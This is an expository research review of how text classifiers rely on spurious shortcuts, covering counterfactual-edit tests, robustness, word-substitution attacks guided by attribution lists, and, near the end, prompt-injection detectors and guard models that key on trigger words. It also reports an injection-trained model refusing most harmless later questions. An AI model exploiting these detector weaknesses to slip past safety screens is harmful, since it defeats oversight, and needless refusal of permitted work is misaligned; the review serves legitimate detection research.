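| More than two words in both sentences | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both models |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both models |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both models |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT only |
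| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" in one sentence and "nothing" in the other | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither model |

(The paper's introduction gives the odds ratio of 2.86 for "never" alone, but in the detailed results it belongs to a list of 21 negation words.)

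UNMASK can test for overlap and length, which LIME's word scores can't show, because a rule can count shared words or compare two lengths.

The odds ratio is a poor guide to the size of the shift. Word overlap has one of the lower ratios but the largest effect, perhaps because it is common. Of the entailed pairs, 88.5% have more than two words in common. Training can lower the loss far less by using a feature that appears in only 1% of the pairs.

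The result for the last feature in the table is inconclusive, though Ravuru and Srivastava also cite it as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. The feature's mean shift of −7.4 points was larger than that of two features that UNMASK confirmed for BERT, but with only 27 edited pairs, it wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.113). Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The feature is also nearly a special case of the opposite absolutes, which BERT did use according to the same test.

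The odds ratio of 10.01 is uncertain. The published rates imply that only about six pairs in the confirmation data had the feature, five of them contradictions. One more pair with the feature but a different label would have roughly halved the ratio.

The comparison between BERT and RoBERTa is better evidence that a feature's correlation with a label doesn't determine how much a model uses it. Both models were trained on the same data, so each feature's odds ratio was the same for both. Yet three features that shifted BERT's predictions by 7 to 10 points shifted RoBERTa's by less than 3.

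### Identity terms and insults in toxic comments

Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the procedure on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled as toxic or not. UNMASK confirmed all ten features for both models. Six of them contained terms for religious, racial or sexual identities, such as "Muslim", "black" and "gay". Removing these features from toxic comments lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 points on average, although the edited comments were supposed to remain toxic.

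These figures are an upper limit on what each feature contributes, because if a comment contained several of the ten features, GPT-4o removed them together and the whole shift was counted toward each one. In a stricter test that removed one feature and preserved the others, all ten except the use of interjections still passed for BERT.

The largest shift, −66.8 points, came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are real evidence of toxicity, so a correct "toxic" label that rests on one would be trustworthy under Tung and colleagues' definition. But UNMASK lists insults as spurious, alongside identity terms. The test shows that the classifier depends on a feature, but a person has to decide whether that feature is sound evidence.

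### The sentiment result

Ravuru and Srivastava applied UNMASK to BERT classifiers of film reviews and found none of the tested features in use. The method selected ten features for IMDB and ten for SST-2, all based on evaluative words such as "terrible" and "superb", with an average odds ratio of about 5. Eight of the IMDB features and five of the SST-2 features had enough texts to be tested. None passed, and the mean shifts were only −0.67 points on IMDB and −0.26 points on SST-2.

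The researchers expected this result. They argue that sentiment words correlate with the label because reviews use them to express sentiment, whereas overlap and negation are logically independent of whether one sentence follows from another. They also describe the sentiment words as correlations that the models have learned to ignore, but it would be surprising if a classifier of film reviews ignored "terrible" and "superb".

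A simpler explanation for the small shifts is that the edits preserve each review's sentiment. A negative review that loses "terrible" must still express a negative opinion in other words, and those words can keep the classifier confident even if it relied heavily on "terrible" in the original. IMDB reviews are also long, averaging 231 words and word pieces, so they usually contain plenty of other evidence. The small shifts therefore show that BERT did not need the removed words, but it may still have used them.

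Another of their experiments supports this explanation. When they used a method called LEACE to erase the information about the eight IMDB features from BERT's internal representation, accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.07% to 72.22%. This suggests that BERT did use what the words express. They describe LEACE as a coarser intervention than removing words, so it may also have erased related information.

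The result also provides little evidence about real shortcuts in film reviews, such as "Titanic" or "Spielberg" (Wang and Culotta, 2020, *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*). UNMASK selected no names like these, possibly because they are much rarer than evaluative words, so its test could not show whether BERT relied on them.

### Retraining with the discovered features

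If UNMASK has found real shortcuts, discouraging a model from using them should improve its performance on data where they fail. Ravuru and Srivastava tested this on HANS, a dataset with many sentence pairs for which word overlap gives the wrong answer. The most successful method trained BERT together with a small model given only the discovered features, which reduced the benefit of BERT learning them itself. It also gave extra weight to uncommon combinations of feature and label.

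BERT's accuracy on HANS rose by 12.58 points, from 52.41% to 64.99%, and its accuracy on MultiNLI fell by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa started higher on HANS, at 74.48%, and gained 4.08 points. The breakdown for BERT covers the half of HANS where each overlap rule fails.

| Overlap rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any hypothesis built from the premise's words follows | 9.5% | 55.5% |
| Any unbroken run of the premise's words follows | 1.4% | 19.3% |
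| Any complete clause or phrase in the premise follows | 5.3% | 34.7% |

BERT still got most of the pairs in the last two rows wrong. The gain in the first row also varied greatly between training runs.

A list of features that was easier to produce, the ten words most strongly associated with the labels, achieved much of the improvement. With a simpler version of the same training method, these words raised accuracy on HANS to 60.5%, compared with 63.8% for UNMASK's features. The researchers ran the experiment with the word list only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain. UNMASK's gain on HANS is therefore only weak evidence that the edits identified the right features.

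On CivilComments, retraining on groups built from UNMASK's rules raised BERT's accuracy on its worst combination of identity and label from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study had reached 70.1% using groups labelled by hand.

### What else an edit changes

A shift in probability is evidence about a feature only if the edit changes nothing else that affects the prediction. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that this is never quite possible in text, because every edit combines the intended change with a particular wording. To test whether a patient's gender affects a medical model's prediction, for example, a researcher could change an explicit statement of gender or only the pronouns. The two edits might affect the prediction differently even though both change the same fact.

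An edit can also change the true label by accident. Ravuru and Srivastava had one reviewer check 100 accepted edits, and the true label stayed the same in 94 of them: 45 of the 50 inference pairs and 49 of the 50 comments. They describe all five label changes in the inference pairs as borderline, such as when "never" became "rarely".

Even a few failures could affect the smaller results. If 10% of edits changed the true label, and the classifier correctly lowered its probability by 50 points on each of them, the mean shift would be −5 points even if the classifier used no shortcut. That is beyond UNMASK's limit of −3. The audit covered only five edits per feature, too few to show whether failures were more common for some features than for others.

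An edit can also remove too little. The new hypothesis about the Nepalese temples contains "cannot", which isn't on UNMASK's list of negations, although "can't" is. The negation is therefore counted as removed. If BERT responds to "cannot" as it does to "not", the shift will underestimate how much BERT relies on negation.

Researchers have proposed several controls for these problems. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) accepts an edit only if two language models agree that it changed the intended feature, preserved the target and introduced no other major change or loss of fluency. It also uses placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms, to measure how much the output changes when nothing important in the text has. *RATE* (2024), which studies models that score text quality, rewrites text twice. If the first rewrite removes a feature and the second restores it, the result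 should score the same as the original. A difference would mean that rewriting had changed something else.

Controls do not help with a shortcut that nobody can write as a rule. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that, for this reason, UNMASK cannot find shortcuts based on topic or style. For example, a classifier that recognised a frequent poster by his way of arguing would pass every test for reliance on names and header words.

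### From an average to a single prediction

UNMASK's verdict describes how a model responds to a feature on average, and individual texts can differ widely. For negation words, the test on one BERT model used 421 pairs and gave a *t* of −5.75. With a mean shift of about −7.9 points, the standard deviation must have been roughly

7.9 × √421 / 5.75 ≈ 28 points.

The shifts therefore varied widely around the average. Some predictions probably depended heavily on the negation word, while others hardly changed or moved the other way. A reviewer who knows only that BERT uses negation can't tell whether a particular "contradiction" prediction rests on it.

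The same measurement can answer that question if it isn't averaged over a dataset. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) defines the effect of an edit on one prediction as the classifier's output for the edited text minus its output for the original. For the paper, crowd workers changed one aspect of a restaurant review, such as the food or the service, and five people rated each version. The ratings show how much a prediction should change. In the paper's example, a four-star review with excellent lobster and a rude waiter becomes a two-star review when the lobster is terrible.

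A reviewer could check one correct prediction by combining several edits of the same text. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a newsgroup post "Atheism", and the reviewer suspects that it relied on the header. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Version of the post | True label | Probability of "Atheism" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Atheism | 0.90 |
| Some neutral words replaced with synonyms | Atheism | 0.89 |
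| Header removed | Atheism | 0.42 |
| Argument rewritten as a Christian's, header kept | Christianity | 0.81 |

Removing the header lowers the probability by 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the placebo edit, so the label depends on the header. The last row shows that the classifier hardly responds to what the writer says about religion. Together, these results are good reason to call the original prediction untrustworthy. With real texts, the reviewer would need several versions of each edit, because one unusual wording could produce a large shift.

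The reviewer should also remove related shortcuts such as "Posting" and "Host" together, because duplicates can hide each other's effect, as they do in word omission. High confidence can also hide an effect. Classifiers compute a raw score and then convert it to a probability. With two classes, a fall in the raw score from 8 to 4 lowers the probability only from 0.9997 to 0.982, which is below UNMASK's limit of three percentage points but noticeable in the raw scores.

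The reviewer also has to know what to remove. Attributions could suggest candidates, since an edit can test a suspicious word even if the attribution is unreliable. For the Amazon review that complained of a product being "too slow", a reviewer could rewrite the sentences without "back" and "through" but keep the complaint. If the label stayed negative and the score barely moved, the classifier did not need those words, and the fact that TOKI flagged them would be a weaker reason to doubt the prediction.

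## Where the two judgements separate and where they overlap

Tung and colleagues made edits of this kind to the Amazon review and used the results to argue that judging a prediction's evidence differs from testing its robustness. A prediction is robust if it stays the same under a stated set of small changes to the text. Robustness links judging evidence to detecting attacks, because an attack can succeed only if the prediction is not robust. If every untrustworthy prediction also lacked robustness, testing for robustness would find all the untrustworthy ones.

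### Three edits to the Amazon review

LIME had attributed the correct "negative" label mainly to "back", "the", "anything" and "through". None of the edits changed how a person would judge the text.

| Edit | Effect on the label |
|---|---|
| Replace words in the negative review with synonyms | Stays negative |
| Delete some of the top words from the negative review | Changes to positive |
| Insert "back", "through" and "anything" into a positive review | Changes to negative |

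For the first edit, Tung and colleagues used TextAttack, a program that runs published attacks automatically. They also wrote one version by hand, replacing ten words that LIME had marked as evidence for "negative". For example, they changed "back" to "end", "anything" to "whatsoever" and "through" to "by". Neither attempt changed the label. They conclude that a prediction can be robust against such attacks and still untrustworthy, and that robustness testing would not have revealed the problem.

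The deletions and insertions are good evidence that these common words influenced the classifier. Deleting them moved one review away from "negative", and inserting them moved another towards it. Deleting "the" or "through" can leave a broken sentence, but a reaction to bad grammar alone would not easily explain both changes.

The handwritten version makes the example less clear-cut. It also replaced "back", "anything" and "through", so the classifier did not depend on those exact words. Perhaps it treats "by" much like "through" because their embeddings are similar. The ten replaced words also included "slow" and "not", so LIME had given at least some weight to the complaint itself.

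### Robustness depends on the allowed changes

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) gives a formal definition of the changes in a synonym attack. Each word *xᵢ* of a text *x* has a set *S*(*x*, *i*) of allowed replacements, which includes the word itself. If *y* is the true label, the allowed versions of the text are

*B*(*x*, *y*) = {(*x̃*, *y*) : *x̃ᵢ* ∈ *S*(*x*, *i*) for every *i*}.

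A prediction is robust in this sense if the classifier assigns the label *y* to every text in the set. These texts all have the same number of words, so the set contains no texts made by deleting or inserting words.

Even this limited set is usually too large to test one text at a time. If ten words have one alternative each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, and the handwritten version of the Amazon review is only one of them. With four alternatives each, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million. The failed attacks therefore don't rule out a version that changes the label.

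Tung and colleagues define robustness more broadly, as keeping the same prediction under changes that do not affect a person's judgement, and they give removing inessential words as an example of a minor change. Deleting inessential words such as "back" or "through" reversed the label, so the prediction was not robust by their definition, and a robustness test that included deletions could have found the fault. The example supports a narrower claim, that synonym attacks can miss a classifier's reliance on irrelevant words.

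*The King is Naked* (2021) defines robustness relative to a rule for changing the text, such as replacing words with ones that have similar embeddings. A model that is robust under one rule may not be robust under another. According to the survey *When to Trust AI* (2023), models trained to withstand word substitution still lacked robustness to changes in syntax and meaning.

### Robust but untrustworthy, and the reverse

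Testing robustness against a wider set of changes would expose many more shortcuts. Let *x* be a text with a shortcut and *x*⁻ the same text without it. Removing the shortcut doesn't change the true label, so any set that contains all label-preserving changes includes this removal. If the prediction depends on the shortcut, then *f*(*x*⁻) ≠ *f*(*x*), and the prediction is not robust to that set. UNMASK's edits in effect test robustness to changes in one named feature.

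Some untrustworthy predictions would pass even the widest test of this kind. A classifier that labels every text "negative" is right about every negative review, and no label-preserving change can alter its output, but it uses no evidence. A more realistic classifier might output "negative" whenever it detects no praise. Tung and colleagues are therefore right that a prediction can be both robust and untrustworthy, though the Amazon review is not a good example.

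*Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) calls a model fickle if its answer changes when the label should stay the same, and obstinate if its answer stays the same when the label should change. A classifier that always answers "negative" is never fickle but completely obstinate. To catch it, testers have to change the true label, for example by replacing words with their opposites or adding a negation. Contrast sets would expose it because most of their edits change the true label.

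A prediction can also be trustworthy without being robust. One film review in the study by Tung and colleagues calls *Naqoyqatsi* "banal in its message", and a classifier correctly labelled the review negative. Replacing "banal" with "insipid" changed the label to positive. This suggests the original label depended on "banal", which is sound evidence of a negative opinion. The classifier apparently had not learned that "insipid" expresses the same criticism.

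### Which method should raise an alarm

The table combines the two questions. The example in the third row is invented.

| Text and label | Evidence | Example | Attack detector | Trustworthiness check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched, correct | Sound | A post labelled "Atheism" because of "atheist" and "belief" | No alarm | No alarm |
| Untouched, correct | Unsound | A post labelled "Atheism" because of "Posting" | No alarm | Alarm |
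| Attacked, still correct | Sound | "Banal" becomes "dull", and the label stays negative because of "dull" | Alarm, if failed attacks count | No alarm |
| Attacked, still correct | Unsound | The Amazon review after the ten replacements, if the label still rests on words such as "by" and "end" | Alarm, if failed attacks count | Alarm |
| Attacked, now wrong | Not assessed | "Banal" becomes "insipid", and the label changes to positive | Alarm | Does not apply |

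Whether failed attacks should count depends on the detector's purpose. A moderator who wants to know who is trying to evade a filter would want an alarm for them, but someone who only cares about correct labels would find that alarm a nuisance.

### The history of the text and the grounds of the label

The two questions would remain distinct even if both methods worked perfectly. Suppose a customer happens to write exactly the sentence that the attack on the *Naqoyqatsi* review produced, with "insipid" in it. The classifier would give both copies the same label on the same grounds, though an attacker altered only one of them. A detector that sees only the text can't tell them apart, so it can only estimate a text's history from the traces that attacks tend to leave.

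Suppose two classifiers correctly label the same untouched post "Atheism", one because of the word "Posting" and the other because of the word "atheist". Whether the post was tampered with depends only on the text, so the answer is the same for both classifiers, but only the second relies on sound evidence. Retraining the first classifier could make its prediction trustworthy without any change to the text.

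Tampering is a reason to investigate the sender, while unsound evidence is a reason to repair the classifier or its training data.

Whether an attack succeeds depends on the classifier, and unsound evidence can help the attacker. For example, Tung and colleagues describe the original prediction for the positive Amazon review as trustworthy, yet inserting three irrelevant words reversed it. Checking that prediction alone would have given no warning, but the weakness was visible in the explanation of the negative review. Checking one prediction can therefore reveal a fault that an attacker could exploit in another text.

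### Attacks guided by TOKI's word lists

Tung and colleagues used this connection to design an attack that aims to weaken the valid associations behind a label and strengthen misleading ones, using TOKI's word lists as a guide. They compared it with A2T, an existing attack that chooses replacements only by similarity of meaning.

On Amazon reviews, the guided attack succeeded in 36.2% of attempts and A2T in 18.7%. On one collection of film reviews, both succeeded in 99.4%, probably because the classifier used there was simple. The guided attack succeeded more often on the other nine collections, by 0.2 to 16.6 percentage points.

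Tung and colleagues say these results highlight the harm that untrustworthy predictions can do. But they did not report the attack's success separately for predictions that TOKI rated trustworthy and untrustworthy, so the results don't show whether untrustworthy predictions are easier to attack. An attack that uses knowledge of which words a classifier associates with each class should do better against sound predictions too, as the "banal" example suggests.

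Some of the attacks may also have succeeded because they changed the text's meaning. In a post about the causes of a mental-health problem, the guided attack replaced "depression" with "stressors", and the label changed from "medication" to "jobs and careers". A person might also think the new version is closer to a problem at work.

A rough comparison is possible between whole collections. The table uses A2T's success rates because that attack does not depend on TOKI.

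| Collection | Untrustworthy predictions | Classifier's accuracy | A2T's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue reports | 2% | 94.5% | 16.8% |
| HateXplain | 9% | 79.7% | 32.5% |
| CAMS | 38% | 39.7% | 76.5% |

Attacks succeeded more often on collections where untrustworthy predictions were more common. This could be because unsound evidence makes predictions easier to attack, but the classifiers were also less accurate on those collections, and a weak classifier may be easier to attack for many reasons. The collections also differ in their texts, their classes and the way people judged the explanations. A better test would attack the individual predictions in TOKI's benchmark and compare the success rates for those labelled trustworthy and those labelled untrustworthy.

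### Whether attack detectors would notice a shortcut

A prediction that depends on a shortcut can change when words are hidden or replaced, so detectors that look for such changes might flag some texts that were not attacked. Whether a detector flags such a text depends on which words it hides or replaces.

FGWS replaces only rare words, so it would leave "back", "the" and "through" unchanged. RTD-Guard hides the words that look most out of place, and common words in a natural sentence seldom look out of place. Neither method is likely to flag the original Amazon review.

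GPS seems more likely to react, because it hides the words that most influence the classifier. But it hides them one at a time, so "Posting" could keep the prediction stable while "Host" is hidden, and vice versa, as can happen with word omission. A text with a repeated shortcut could therefore look more stable than one with a single piece of sound evidence.

Tuck and Verma did not group their unaltered texts by the evidence behind the labels, so their averages don't show whether relying on a shortcut raises sensitivity.

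Another of their results suggests that such alarms are possible. They tested whether detection was more accurate when the importance scores ranked the altered words near the top. The correlation was 0.90 for news items and 0.72 for restaurant reviews, but only 0.26 for film reviews, which was not statistically significant. GPS may therefore detect an attacked film review by its general instability, without locating the altered words. If so, it might also flag an unaltered review that was unstable for some other reason.

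Researchers could test whether the two tasks overlap by planting a shortcut in a classifier, as Bastings and colleagues did. They would then run a detector of attacked or unfamiliar inputs on two groups of unattacked, correctly classified texts. In the first group, the classifier's label would depend on the planted tokens, and in the second, on ordinary words. A higher alarm rate in the first group would show that the tasks overlap.

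*RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) showed that attackers can make detectors flag texts that the classifier still labels correctly, so a flag does not prove that the label is wrong.

### Shortcuts in attack detectors

An attack detector that learns from examples is itself a text classifier, with classes such as "attack" and "harmless", so it too can be right for the wrong reasons. The clearest recent evidence comes from detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a developer's instructions to a language model. Prompt injection adds instructions instead of disguising words, but the training problem is the same. If words such as "override" are common in the attack examples and rare in the harmless ones, a detector can learn to detect those words instead of the intent to attack.

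In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five such detectors on ordinary harmless prompts and on 113 harmless prompts containing trigger words common in attacks. They then removed the trigger words and ran the detectors again. The table shows the share of prompts each detector flagged.

| Detector | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with trigger words | Same prompts, trigger words removed |
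|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns give the fairer comparison, because the ordinary prompts differ from the others in more than their trigger words. Removing the trigger words eliminated about 85% of PromptGuard 2's false alarms and 56% of ProtectAI's, but only 18% of LakeraGuard's. Something else about these prompts, perhaps their subject, probably explains most of LakeraGuard's alarms. Deepset flagged nearly all the prompts with or without the trigger words, so the words could add very few alarms.

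Li and colleagues conclude that surface patterns, not intent, drive the alarms. The evidence for trigger words is strong for two of the five detectors and much weaker for the other three.

A detector's false alarms cast doubt on some of its correct predictions. If it flags a harmless prompt because of the word "override", it may well flag real attacks for the same reason. TOKI would probably rate those correct alarms as trustworthy, because "override" is related in meaning to an attack. Harmless prompts that contain the word reveal the problem because they have no hostile intent.

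A model can also use position in the prompt as a shortcut. Li and colleagues gave language models two harmless exam questions in a single prompt. A version of Llama 3 trained to resist prompt injection refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Without that training, the model refused 0.5% and 4%, respectively. Attacks in the training data often come late in the prompt, so the model had apparently learned to treat later text as suspicious, a shortcut that a list of important words would not reveal.

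A detector can score well on ordinary test data and still have such problems. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that a detector with an F1 score above 0.98 on its test data still flagged about a third of 872 harmless prompts on security-related subjects. They chose these prompts to provoke false alarms, so the figure doesn't estimate how often the detector raises false alarms in everyday use.

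Shire and Kim trained three kinds of detector and tried alarm thresholds across the whole range. On the 872 prompts, none combined an F1 score of at least 0.95 with a false alarm rate of 10% or less at any threshold they tried.

They also retrained two of the detectors with harmless prompts that resembled attacks. This almost eliminated false alarms on similar prompts written for the benchmark, but many remained on the 872 prompts from public collections. The detectors seem to have learned to recognise the new examples without learning what makes a prompt harmless, much as BERT did after retraining on sentences like those in HANS. Shire and Kim suggest, as an interpretation, that learned surface features are the cause.

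Guard models, which screen prompts for safety problems, differ in their sensitivity to trigger words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares them on harmless prompts with one, two or three trigger words. Granite's false alarm rate rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three, while LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma raised no false alarms. The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence that these two models' correct alarms rest on sound evidence, because a model that rarely flagged prompt injection would also raise few false alarms on this test.
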